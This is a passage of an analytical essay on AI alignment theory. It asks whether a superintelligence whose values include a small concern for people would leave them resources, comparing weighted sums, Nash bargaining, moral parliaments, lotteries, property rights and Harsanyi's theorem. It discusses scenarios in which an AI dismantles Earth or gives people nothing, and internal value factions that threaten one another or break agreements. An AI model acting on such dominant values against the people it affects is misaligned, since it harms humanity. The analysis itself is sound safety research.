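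The share also stays the same fraction however large the stock of resources is. An AI that discovered a billion more galaxies would still give people a tenth of them. Greenblatt described this kind of fixed-fraction caring, and bargaining is one way an AI could come to have it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers and use the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory as its exponent, which is a natural choice. But an AI with a minor value concerning people may simply care about both computers and people without being uncertain about anything, and then there is no probability to use as the exponent.

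The proportional share could also come from counting. Suppose an AI consists of ten equally influential parts, one that cares about people and nine that care about computers. The unweighted product over all ten is x(1 − x)⁹, which is highest when people's share, x, is 0.1. This fits Christiano's picture of an economy of subagents, some fraction of which are kind. But the result depends on how one counts. If the nine computer-loving parts were really one part, people would get half, and if they were two, people would get a third. The weighted version avoids this problem, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, because splitting a theory into two copies and dividing its exponent between them leaves the product unchanged. Something must still fix each group's total exponent. Calling an AI "ten equal parts" assumes the answer unless something in the system makes the parts equal.

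The choice is disputed even for moral theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, calls the use of the weighted version "undermotivated". Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, later built a model that gives a proportional split with equal exponents. They develop an idea that Plant (2022) outlined in *Wheeling and dealing*, and treat the theories as traders in a market. Each trader starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it alone or make deals.

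Suppose a donor has 60 percent credence in a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and 40 percent in one that favors local soup kitchens. Each theory rates a dollar for its own cause as five times as good as a dollar for the other. If the theories' scores are comparable, a weighted sum gives all the money to deworming. In the market model, no trade would benefit both theories, so 60 percent of the money goes to deworming and 40 percent to soup kitchens.

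Deals can move the result away from a proportional split. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who gives equal weight to a theory on which more happy people make the world better and a theory on which creating people is gravely wrong. If each theory's bargainer spent its half of the money alone, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their effects would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so the bargainers agree to spend everything on those.

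An AI whose values each controlled their own part of the resources could reach a proportional split in the same way. The weights would then affect the split only by setting how much each value controlled before bargaining began.

### The fallback formula

One formula covers both routes to a proportional share. Let h be what people would get without an agreement and o what the other values would get, both as fractions of the stock. Agreement creates a surplus of 1 − h − o. If people get an amount y of this surplus, the bargain maximizes

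y^w (1 − h − o − y)^(1−w).

This is the earlier problem with a smaller stock, so y is w times the surplus. People's total share is therefore

x = h + w(1 − h − o).

The table applies the formula to an AI whose human term has a weight of a tenth.

| What happens without an agreement | Human fallback | Other fallback | Surplus | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use anything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 percent |
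| The other values carry on alone but waste a tenth of the stock | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 percent |
| Each side uses a proportional share | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 percent |
| The other values carry on alone and waste nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 percent |

In the third row there is no surplus to divide, so the exponents make no difference. In the fourth row the human term has no leverage, and the bargain, like the weighted sum, gives people nothing.

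The second row matters most for very small weights. If the other values could act without the human term and would waste only a fraction e of the stock, people get w times e. At a weight of one millionth, e must be at least a thousandth for people to get the billionth of the stock that preserving Earth might take. A superintelligence whose main values could block or ignore a minor one at almost no loss would give people a share far smaller than the human term's weight.

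Some fallbacks would protect people however small the human term's weight, because no agreement can leave a party worse off than its fallback. Suppose the AI would leave the world as it is if there were no agreement. A human term that concerned only the survival of people now alive would then get almost its full score from the fallback, so no agreement could include killing them, even if the term's weight were a trillionth.

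### When the bargain is a lottery and when it is a corner

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved two general results for choices between two basic options and any lottery over them. In the running example, the options would be giving the whole stock to people and giving it all to the other values. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the fallback gives each party the worst it could get from either option, which here is zero for both. The Nash solution then matches a lottery that makes one party dictator, with each party's chance equal to its weight, so people would have a 10 percent chance of getting everything.

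If both values are linear, the Nash rule ranks this lottery equally with a guaranteed split of one tenth and nine tenths, because the two are equally good for each side. People would prefer the guaranteed split, since a tenth of all resources would support everyone alive many times over, while the lottery would leave them with nothing nine times out of ten. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the bargaining approach. They doubt that donors who like to split their money between causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. An AI's bargain would favor the guaranteed split if the human term had any diminishing returns, because that split would then score higher for the human term and no lower for the rest.

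Proposition 3 covers the other fallbacks. On a graph of the two parties' utilities, the lotteries between the options form a straight line. If this line is extended in both directions to the parties' fallback levels, one point on it corresponds to the lottery between dictators. The Nash solution is the available point closest to that one. If the dictator lottery's point lies beyond the real options, the solution is a corner, meaning the option nearest that point.

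If the fallback formula gives a result below zero, people get nothing, and if it gives a result above 1, they get everything. The human fallback is −1 if failing to agree would be as bad for people as owning the whole stock would be good. If the other fallback is zero, the formula then gives −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, so people get nothing. The same would happen with any human fallback below about −0.11, because the human side would accept an empty share to avoid the alternative. But even a party with little weight can get everything if disagreement would be much worse for its rival. If people had a fallback of zero and the other values had a fallback of −9, people would get the entire stock with the same weight of a tenth.

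If the fallback depends on the worst thing the AI is able to do, an AI that discovered a new way to make people suffer would give people a smaller share, even if none of its values favored using the discovery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with a philanthropist who receives three serious grant applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. Both of the philanthropist's moral theories give the fourth the lowest score, and one rates it as terrible, so it should not affect the choice among the other three. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest finding each party's worst outcome only among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiments. A designer could adopt that rule, but bargaining among an AI's values might not follow it.

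### Whether parts of one mind can disagree

If two companies fail to agree, one can estimate what each would earn separately. It is less clear what failing to agree would mean for two values in one mind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that talk of bargaining between moral theories is "only metaphorical", and that there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. They consider three kinds of fallback: the worst available outcome for each theory, the lottery between dictators, and some outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. In the running example, the first two both give people 10 percent, while the third depends on what people would have if the AI did nothing.

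Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can choose whichever fallback gives the most sensible moral advice, but a prediction about an AI has to use a fallback that matches something the system would actually do. If the AI simply followed its strongest value whenever its values conflicted, the last row of the table would apply.

Separate AIs do have real fallbacks. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that tell each other what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If one insists on 50 percent and the other on 70, bargaining fails and both carry out their fallbacks. DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs will settle on Nash's solution or any similar one, even though each can make binding commitments. If such agents may fail to reach the Nash solution, we cannot assume that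 the values inside a single network would reach it.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives his bargaining solution both from axioms and from a model of the steps by which the players negotiate. The axioms describe what a reasonable agreement would look like. Predicting an AI's behavior would require something like the negotiation model, with steps based on how the system actually makes decisions. How a trained network's values interact, and whether it has a fallback at all, are empirical questions.

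### One large bargain or many small ones

The result of a bargain also depends on how many decisions the parties settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. One is whether to kill one person or let two die, and the other is whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in two moral theories. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless.

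| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | utilitarian +10, common sense −10 | utilitarian +9, common sense +9 |
| Support homeless people | utilitarian −9, common sense −9 | utilitarian −10, common sense +10 |

The theories have equal weight and opposite preferences on each choice, so if they bargain over each one separately, Jenny should toss a coin both times. Each theory then scores zero on average. If they bargain over both choices together, each concedes the issue where it has less at stake. Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, and both theories score 9 out of a possible 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate choices "small worlds" and the combined one a "grand world". They object that the Nash approach's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the situation. A weighted sum does not have this problem as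 long as each theory evaluates the two issues independently.

Whether an AI's values bargain over each resource separately or over everything at once could decide whether people keep Earth. Suppose Earth provides 90 percent of the possible human score, because people already live there, and the distant stars provide the other 10 percent. To the AI's other values, Earth is worth a billionth of all resources. If the values bargain over each resource separately, people get a tenth of Earth, or a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, along with a tenth of the stars. If they bargain over everything at once, people get all of Earth and none of the stars. Both sides then score higher than under separate bargains: the human score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other values' score rises from 0.9 to almost 1.

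Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the scope of a bargain need not be arbitrary. They propose that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at that moment, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should. Nobody can choose a complete plan for the rest of a normal lifetime, so the bargain need not cover everything. By the same standard, a superintelligence that could plan the use of entire galaxies should strike very large bargains, which would favor people with a strong interest in one planet. But decisionism is a proposal about how an agent ought to deliberate, and an AI whose values came into conflict one situation at a time might never strike the large bargain, even if it were clever enough to.

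### Logarithms and the shape of the dispute

As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, Nash bargaining also maximizes a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of the parties' gains over the fallback. With linear values and a fallback of zero, it gives the same division as adding up values with logarithmic returns (k = 1). Much of the difference between the two rules is therefore a difference in how quickly returns diminish. Someone might expect a superintelligence to give people a proportional share either because its values will bargain or because it will add them up and each has sharply diminishing returns.

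The curvature also makes compromises more attractive. Suppose one use of resources serves people and the AI's other values equally, each 70 percent as well as a dedicated use would. An AI that maximized the weighted sum with a human weight of a tenth would ignore this shared use, because each unit would add 0.7 to the total, while a unit dedicated to the other values would add 0.9. Under a bargain with the same weights and a fallback of zero, the AI would put a third of the stock into the shared use and give the rest to the other values. People would score 0.23, instead of the 0.1 they would get from a dedicated tenth of the stock, and the other values would still score 0.9.

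Diminishing returns in one value can shift the results of the two rules in opposite directions. Suppose the human score is the square root of people's share, while the other score stays linear. At a weight of a tenth, the weighted sum now gives people 0.3 percent instead of nothing, because the first few units are very valuable. The bargain gives them 5.3 percent instead of 10, because a small share satisfies them better and they gain less from a larger one. Lloyd uses a similar case against the Nash approach, seeing no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. In his example, a theory with 60 percent credence and a square-root score faces a rival with a linear one. It gets only about half of the money when the fallback is a lottery between dictators, and 43 percent when the fallback is zero.

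An AI with logarithmic values and an AI that applies the Nash rule to linear values would divide the stock identically, but they could differ over whether to let a random number decide humanity's future. The AI with logarithmic values would never risk leaving people with nothing, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The other AI takes the logarithm only after averaging each party's score over the possible outcomes, so it treats a one-in-ten chance of everything as equal to a certain tenth.

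The Nash rule also conflicts with the axioms behind expected utility. Giving people everything and giving them nothing both have a product of zero, so the rule ranks them equally, but it ranks a coin flip between them above both. An agent that maximized expected utility and was indifferent between two outcomes would also be indifferent between either outcome and the coin flip. An AI that bargained in this way would therefore not, as a whole, be maximizing the expected value of any utility function. This gives some reason to doubt that it would keep bargaining after thinking about its own decisions.

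In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum, mainly because of how it treats gambles and the problem of small worlds. They had softened this judgment by the published version of 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote as finding the Nash approach neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior". These judgments are about how a morally uncertain person ought to decide, but an AI's training could produce a rule that philosophers would reject.

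### When people need only a limited amount

For the small needs at the center of the debate about survival, the bargain and the weighted sum often give people the same share. Let s again be the fraction of the stock that fully satisfies the human term. With a fallback of zero, the weighted product increases as people's share rises towards w. If s is less than w, the human term is fully satisfied before people's share reaches w, so the bargain gives them s. The weighted sum also gives them s, because w is then above the weighted sum's threshold of s/(1 + s). If s is greater than w, the bargain gives people w, while the weighted sum usually gives them nothing.

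| What people can use | Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | Bargain, w = 0.1 | Weighted sum, w = one millionth | Bargain, w = one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth of the stock | one billionth | one billionth | one billionth | one billionth |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 0 | one millionth |
| 50 percent | 0 | 10 percent | 0 | one millionth |
| The whole stock | 0 | 10 percent | 0 | one millionth |

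People do better under the weighted sum in a narrow range of cases. For example, if they have a weight of a tenth and need 11 percent of the stock, the weighted sum gives them the full 11 percent, while the bargain gives them only 10 percent.

If keeping people alive on Earth takes a billionth of all resources, an AI that gives human ends a weight of one millionth would do it under either Nash bargaining or a weighted sum. The two rules differ over human ends that keep benefiting from more resources, such as settling other planets or creating new generations in other galaxies. The AI would put some resources into these under Nash bargaining, but none under a weighted sum if its other values were linear.

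The weighted sum and the bargain also differ when the weight is smaller than the need. Suppose people need a billionth of the resources to survive and the human term's weight is a ten-billionth. The weighted sum gives them nothing, and the bargain gives them a tenth of what they need. If anything less than the full amount would save nobody, the best bargain would be a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of sparing everyone.

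The rules' matching results assume that both sides would get nothing if bargaining failed. If the other values would instead get the whole stock, the bargain gives people nothing, even if they need only a billionth of it and the human term has a weight of a tenth. The bargain meets that need in full only if the other values would lose at least a hundred-millionth of the stock by failing to agree. An AI that maximized a weighted sum would spare people even if the human term had no bargaining power, because it would count their survival as part of its own success.

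## The moral parliament: votes, lotteries and guaranteed shares

A moral parliament adds voting to the bargaining. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed this model, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, for people who do not know which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person follows the parliament's decisions. Bostrom's example is someone with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. This person would live selfishly in most respects but might donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues in exchange.

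In the running example, the AI's parliament would have ten delegates for the human term and ninety for everything else it values. The voting rule determines whether the ten get a tenth of the resources, a one-in-ten chance of getting all of them, or nothing.

### Seats for theories and seats for wants

Bostrom's delegates represent rival theories, at most one of which is true, so a person could in principle settle the matter by learning more. Lloyd imagines an infallible oracle who sells the answer. In his example, the delegates of two theories with equal credence would reach a compromise worth 900 to each, while either could score 1,000 with full control. Each delegate is certain that the oracle will confirm its own theory, so both would agree to pay any price below 100. An AI that simply wants both enormous computers and human welfare isn't compromising because it might be wrong, so greater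 knowledge would not by itself make its parliament unnecessary.

Philosophers can also decide how their imaginary delegates behave. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to make the proposal precise, Bostrom says that delegates should not use blackmail and that he and Ord have no rule for setting the agenda. A model that gives advice can leave these questions open for a while. In a real AI, the parts acting as delegates might threaten one another, and the process that generated plans would in effect set the agenda. If the AI never considered leaving Earth alone, ten delegates who wanted that could not vote for it.

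The number of seats might also vary with the situation. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when context changes the weight of each theory under moral uncertainty, some aggregation rules can override a unanimous preference. Suppose plan A scores 6 on an AI's value for computers and 2 on its human term, while plan B scores 5 and 1. Plan A is better on both. But if the AI judged plan A while only the human term was active, and plan B while only the value for computers was active, it would compare 2 with 5 and choose plan B.

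### Why seats do not guarantee influence

Under majority rule, ninety united delegates win every vote. They need no help from the other ten, who therefore have nothing to trade. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, point out that even a faction with 49 percent of the seats may be unable to influence any decision.

The ten delegates could be decisive if the others were divided. Suppose 45 want computers, 45 want to prove theorems, and the two groups cannot use the same machines. Any two of the three blocs then form a majority, so the ten have as much voting power as either group of 45. A bloc's Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that bloc's arrival creates the majority. Here it is one third for each bloc.

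That power might not last, because no division of the stock among the three blocs is stable. If the human delegates agreed with the computer bloc to take half each, the theorem bloc could offer them 60 percent and keep 40. The two larger blocs could also agree to split everything between themselves and leave people with nothing. As with a weighted sum, people do best when the AI's other values have little in common, but in a parliament the other two blocs can still ally against them.

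Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the weighted sum is one possible voting rule. A parliament maximizes a weighted sum if its delegates score each option honestly, they make no deals, and the option with the highest total wins. In the running example, this parliament would give people nothing. Newberry and Ord also describe a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, which amounts to following a single favorite theory. We can therefore predict very little from the claim that an AI has an internal parliament until someone specifies the voting rule.

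Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program for exploring charitable decisions, shows how much the decision rule can matter. Its developers filled a parliament to resemble the effective altruism community, with about two thirds of the seats for forms of utilitarianism, and had the same delegates choose among the same nine imaginary projects under different rules. Following the theory with the most seats led to spending on global catastrophic risks. Maximizing the weighted sum sent the money to AI safety and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favored shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and a market in which each worldview controlled its own budget spread the money most widely.

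### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates in the running example made no deals, people would have a 10 percent chance of getting everything.

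This rule is attractive because it stops a majority from ignoring a minority. It also encourages compromise, since every vote moved from one option to another changes the odds. Newberry and Ord expect even a large majority to make concessions to keep outcomes it badly wants to avoid out of the final lottery.

This could protect Earth. Suppose the delegates vote separately on what to do with Earth and with the rest of the reachable universe. The ten human delegates could offer the other ninety their votes on the rest of the universe in return for all ninety votes on Earth. The others would give up perhaps a billionth of the resources and remove a one-in-ten risk of losing nearly everything else. Even if the human delegates held only a millionth of the seats, removing the risk they posed would be worth about a thousand times as much to the others as Earth. Under majority rule the human delegates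 would pose no such risk, so their offer would be worthless.

Delegates can trade votes only if there are at least two issues. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagined a parliament with a single decision, between options A and B. A is vastly worse under one theory and a tiny bit better under another, slightly more probable theory. If the option with the most votes wins, the parliament chooses A, because the delegates who care intensely have nothing to offer in return for votes. Another commenter suggested adding dummy bills that the parliament would debate but never carry out, so that delegates would always have something to trade. An AI whose conflicts arose one at a time might have the same problem, and nobody would be there to add dummy bills.

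It is also hard to predict what the delegates would agree to. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favors the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. A theory that counts pigs but not clams has 30 percent and favors linguine with clams. A theory that counts all animals has 10 percent and favors lentil curry, and an absolute ban on pork has 20 percent and permits either of the other dishes. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 percent of delegates who represent human welfare like the curry least and have no obvious reason to vote for it. The other 60 percent could outvote them, but half of that majority would have to give up linguine and might want something in return. The verdict seems to depend on deals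 about other issues that the example does not describe.

### A lottery the delegates only believe in

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported. Bostrom's original proposal avoids this by deceiving the delegates, and Newberry and Ord adopt the same approach. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord say we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not.

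Nobody could safely assume this about a superintelligence. If the parts of the system that pushed for computers could learn from past decisions, they would discover that a 90 percent majority always won and would stop making concessions. Even if they never found out, the trick would help people only when the delegates reached a deal. If they voted 90 to 10 instead, the AI would do what the majority wanted.

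Choosing whichever option gets the most votes can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally large blocs rank computers, theorems and habitats for people. The first prefers computers, then theorems, then habitats; the second prefers theorems, then habitats, then computers; and the third prefers habitats, then computers, then theorems. Two thirds of the delegates prefer computers to theorems, two thirds prefer theorems to habitats, and two thirds prefer habitats to computers. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect. They say the problems shrink as the parliament bundles more decisions together, and disappear if it settles everything at once. Settling everything at once would be hopelessly complex for a person, but perhaps less so for a superintelligence.

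Heitzig and Simmons would actually hold the lottery, because they think only chance can share power fairly. In their example, three factions have different favorites, and two of them also like a compromise that the third dislikes. Any deterministic voting method that lets those two factions give the compromise a chance also lets them make the third faction's votes irrelevant.

Their Nash Lottery asks each voter to rate every option, and then chooses the winning probabilities that maximize the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. In the running example, if p is the probability that people get everything, the rule maximizes

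10 ln p + 90 ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.1. The seats therefore do the same work as the exponents in weighted Nash bargaining. Heitzig and Simmons prove that the logarithm is the only function that shares power proportionally in this way. If the voters can find an option that everyone likes almost as much as their favorite, the Nash Lottery selects it with certainty.

They also simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and measured satisfaction on a scale where a voter's least preferred option scored zero and the favorite scored 100 percent. Average satisfaction was about 67 percent under four common majoritarian methods, 61 percent under the Nash Lottery and 57 percent when a randomly drawn ballot decided. Sharing power lowered average satisfaction only modestly, but a majority of the simulated voters typically preferred the majoritarian results. If an AI's dominant values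 could influence how it made decisions, they would tend to push it towards majority rule for the same reason.

### Splitting in proportion

An AI could give each value a share of the resources instead of a chance to control all of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this kind of division for moral theories. They start from Torn Up, the case of the donor who divides her money between deworming and soup kitchens in proportion to her credence in the theories behind them. They think many people find this natural, and note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars in what appears to be a similar way.

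Splitting is attractive in this case because neither charity helps or hinders the other and the decision is important under both theories. But strictly proportional spending can have terrible results when different uses of the resources interfere, as in Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are stuck in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Bricking up either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills them all, while doing nothing lets six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The decision maker is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which each animal's life counts the same, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

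| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Each theory recommends using the bricks on a different shaft, so a literal proportional rule would divide the bricks and produce the worst outcome on both views. The same problem arises in Procreation, where fertility treatment and contraception cancel each other out. Each side does what is best given the other's choice, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

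Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a proportional share should only be the starting point for bargaining, which is how the two sides in Procreation come to agree on malaria nets. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes similar exchanges between people with different moral views, after which each thinks the world is better.

A mineshaft is harder to divide than money, so in Mining Safari each representative receives a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of deciding what happens. Without a deal, Singer's representative can expect a score of 15 and Kagan's 7.5. If both promise to do nothing whoever wins, they score 18 and 9, so they make that promise. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the scores with the deal as 16 and 8, which does not match their own count of survivors, but the representatives would make the same deal with those scores.

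Lottery tickets are less appealing when no deal is possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe someone who could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and who has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires the push and 90 percent in one that forbids it. The lottery would give a 10 percent chance of killing the man. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version that takes the option with the greatest chance of winning. If an AI with a human term of a tenth had to choose between preserving Earth and dismantling it, and no deal was available, the lottery would give Earth a 10 percent chance of being preserved, while under the second version the AI would dismantle it.

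A proportional division of the universe could also fail as the mineshaft did. If people received a tenth of everything, including Earth, and waste heat from nearby industry then boiled the oceans, their share would be worth much less to them than it appeared. They would need an agreement about what the AI did with the other nine tenths. Plant observes that the stronger party does not always want such an agreement. In his example, a theory with £1,000 may prefer to spend its money as it likes, and let a rival with £1 undo a little of the good, than to compromise. A human term with a very small weight could be in that rival's position.

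### Owning a share and trading it

Lloyd develops the idea of ownership further in his property-rights theory. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the decision maker's resources, including working time, and can spend or trade that share or make contracts about future decisions. Unlike delegates in the parliament, who each have a say over everything, each representative has full control over their own share, and no majority can vote to take it away.

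Contracts let each side concentrate on what matters most to it. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The person gives equal credence to two theories, one that mainly values a good sold only now and one that mainly values a good sold only later. If the theories' representatives spend their halves separately, each scores 750. If they agree to buy only the first good now and only the second later, each scores 1,100. An AI's human term might gain from a similar contract, because living people need Earth early in the AI's expansion, while most other galaxies will come within its reach much later. The human side could give up its claim to some of those galaxies in return for protection now.

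Lloyd chooses among possible contracts using a rule based on rankings instead of the Nash product. Each party ranks the contracts that leave nobody worse off than having no contract and that can't be improved for one party without hurting another. The rule selects the contract whose lowest rank from any party is as high as possible. Unlike the Nash solution, this rule also applies to theories whose treatment of risk violates expected utility theory.

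Lloyd does not let old contracts bind a person who has changed their mind. If someone loses most of their credence in a theory, its representative loses most of what it would have been owed. That makes sense for beliefs, since nobody should have to keep serving a theory they reject. But an AI following this principle could accept the human side's concessions today and owe that side nothing later if the AI's concern for people had faded. Lloyd's representatives also believe that their contracts will be strictly enforced. Inside an AI, some part of the system would have to enforce them, and the values that gained from breaking a contract might control that part.

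### A tenth of everything or a one-in-ten chance of it

Ownership gives people a 10 percent share of the resources, while proportional chances voting gives them a 10 percent chance of everything unless the delegates make a deal. If both sides have linear values and nothing is lost by dividing the resources, each side does equally well in expectation under either arrangement. If using everything for one purpose has even a small advantage, the voting is better for both sides.

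Suppose that devoting all resources to a single purpose yields 5 percent more than dividing them, perhaps because the AI needs to design only one kind of industry. The winner of the lottery then scores 1.05 instead of 1. People's expected score is 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105, and the other values' expected score is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945.

| | Human score | Other values' score |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed split | 0.10 | 0.90 |
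| Lottery for everything (expected) | 0.105 | 0.945 |

If both values are linear, all 100 delegates prefer the lottery to the split. Nobody has cheated the human side, but people have a 90 percent chance of getting nothing. With Bostrom's trick, the delegates would reject the split because they believed a lottery would decide the outcome. The vote would then go ninety to ten, and the AI would certainly give people nothing.

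Dividing the resources could also be better than holding a lottery for all of them. If Earth suits people and lifeless rock suits computers, a split produces more than using everything for one purpose, and everyone prefers it. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. But a lottery inside a single mind involves no fight, so a compromise needs some other benefit to be the better choice.

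Most people would benefit from the guarantee itself, because their own needs have steeply diminishing returns. If the human term also has steeply diminishing returns, its delegates will accept a much smaller share to avoid the lottery. Suppose its score is the square root of the resources it receives. The lottery is then worth about 0.102, the same as a guaranteed share of 1.05 percent. The other delegates expect 0.945 from the lottery, so they would agree to guarantee people up to 5.5 percent. Any share between 1.05 and 5.5 percent is better for both sides than the lottery.

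Lloyd's objection to Nash bargaining rests on this effect. His theory with a square-root score would accept a guaranteed 36 percent of the money instead of a 60 percent chance of controlling it all. Starting from ownership avoids this discount, because a theory that already owns 60 percent does not have to give up part of it to escape the risk of ending up with nothing. For people, the discount matters much less than the guarantee. If the human term needs only a billionth of the resources, its delegates can trade their whole chance of winning for that billionth and lose nothing they care about.

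The other delegates would have to agree to guarantee people's needs. In a lottery they lose everything with probability w, so they prefer the guarantee only if it takes less than a fraction w of what they could have had. At a weight of a tenth, they would give up the entire 5 percent advantage of a single purpose to remove that risk. At a weight of one millionth they would not, and people would be left with a one-in-a-million chance of having their needs met. But the delegates would still agree to set aside a billionth of the resources if this left the advantage almost intact, as it probably would.

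The delegates for the human term might also want something different from the people they represent. If the term counts the total number of good human lives, it is linear, and its delegates will prefer a 10 percent chance of 1.05 to a certain 0.10. That gamble would raise the expected number of future humans by 5 percent, but it would risk the lives of the people alive at the time.

Many small lotteries would be much safer than one large one. Lloyd proposes a separate draw for each indivisible unit, and shows that the result approaches a proportional split as the units become smaller. If an AI held an independent draw for each of 20 billion galaxies, with a 10 percent chance for people each time, people would almost certainly get 2 billion galaxies, give or take 200,000. The AI would lose any advantage of using everything for one purpose. Earth would still depend on a single draw, with a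 90 percent chance of going to something else, unless the human delegates had traded some of their chances elsewhere to secure it beforehand.

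## Whether a bargain among values turns into a weighted sum

Bargains, votes and property rights can protect a minor value only while it remains a separate party. A superintelligence could study and redesign its decision process, and according to a well-known argument, a capable agent would then end up maximizing a weighted sum of its values. If so, people's proportional share might last only until the AI had thought carefully about how it makes decisions.

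### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument has three premises:

- Each of the AI's values ranks uncertain prospects in line with the axioms of expected utility.
- So does the AI as a whole, because a capable agent would notice and repair any violation.
- The AI never goes against its values when they agree. If one prospect is at least as good as another according to every value, the AI ranks it at least as high, and it ranks it higher if some value does. Economists call this condition ex-ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out.

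In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that any agent meeting these conditions maximizes a weighted sum. He was writing about societies, so his sum was over individual people rather than values, and he used the result to defend utilitarianism.

Two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which also underlie ordinary utility functions. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states the other two plainly. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that if A is better than B, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better.

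Their proof also applies to the running example. We assume the AI can leave resources idle, and we set its total score to zero when nobody gets anything. We then compare two coin flips.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | People get a tenth and the other values get nine tenths | Nobody gets anything |
| Opposite luck | People get a tenth and the rest lies idle | The other values get nine tenths and the rest lies idle |

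In both coin flips, the human term has a 50% chance of getting a tenth of the resources, and the other values have a 50% chance of getting nine tenths. The flips are equally good for each side, so ex-ante Pareto requires the AI to be indifferent between them. An expected-utility maximizer values a flip at the average of its outcomes, so the total for the full division must equal the total for people's tenth alone plus the total for the other nine tenths alone.

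The same holds for any other amounts, so the AI's total always splits into a human part and a part for everything else. Each part is also a straight line in that side's score, and the slope of the line is that side's weight. A linear human term has the same value for a certain tenth as for a one-in-ten chance of everything. If the other values get nothing either way, the AI must also value the two options equally.

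The theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the sum matches the overall ranking only if one chooses each party's utility scale to make it match, which amounts to choosing the weights. A bargain could therefore set the weights. The theorem's conclusion also concerns only behavior, so the AI need not compute the sum internally.

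Ex-ante Pareto seems hard to give up, because if an AI violated it, a different decision rule could be better by all its values. But Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suspects that some wholes have preferences not held on behalf of any of their parts, and thinks this is likely for a human mind divided into subagents (parts that behave somewhat like agents). The theorem does not cover an AI with such preferences.

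### The axiom that bargaining breaks

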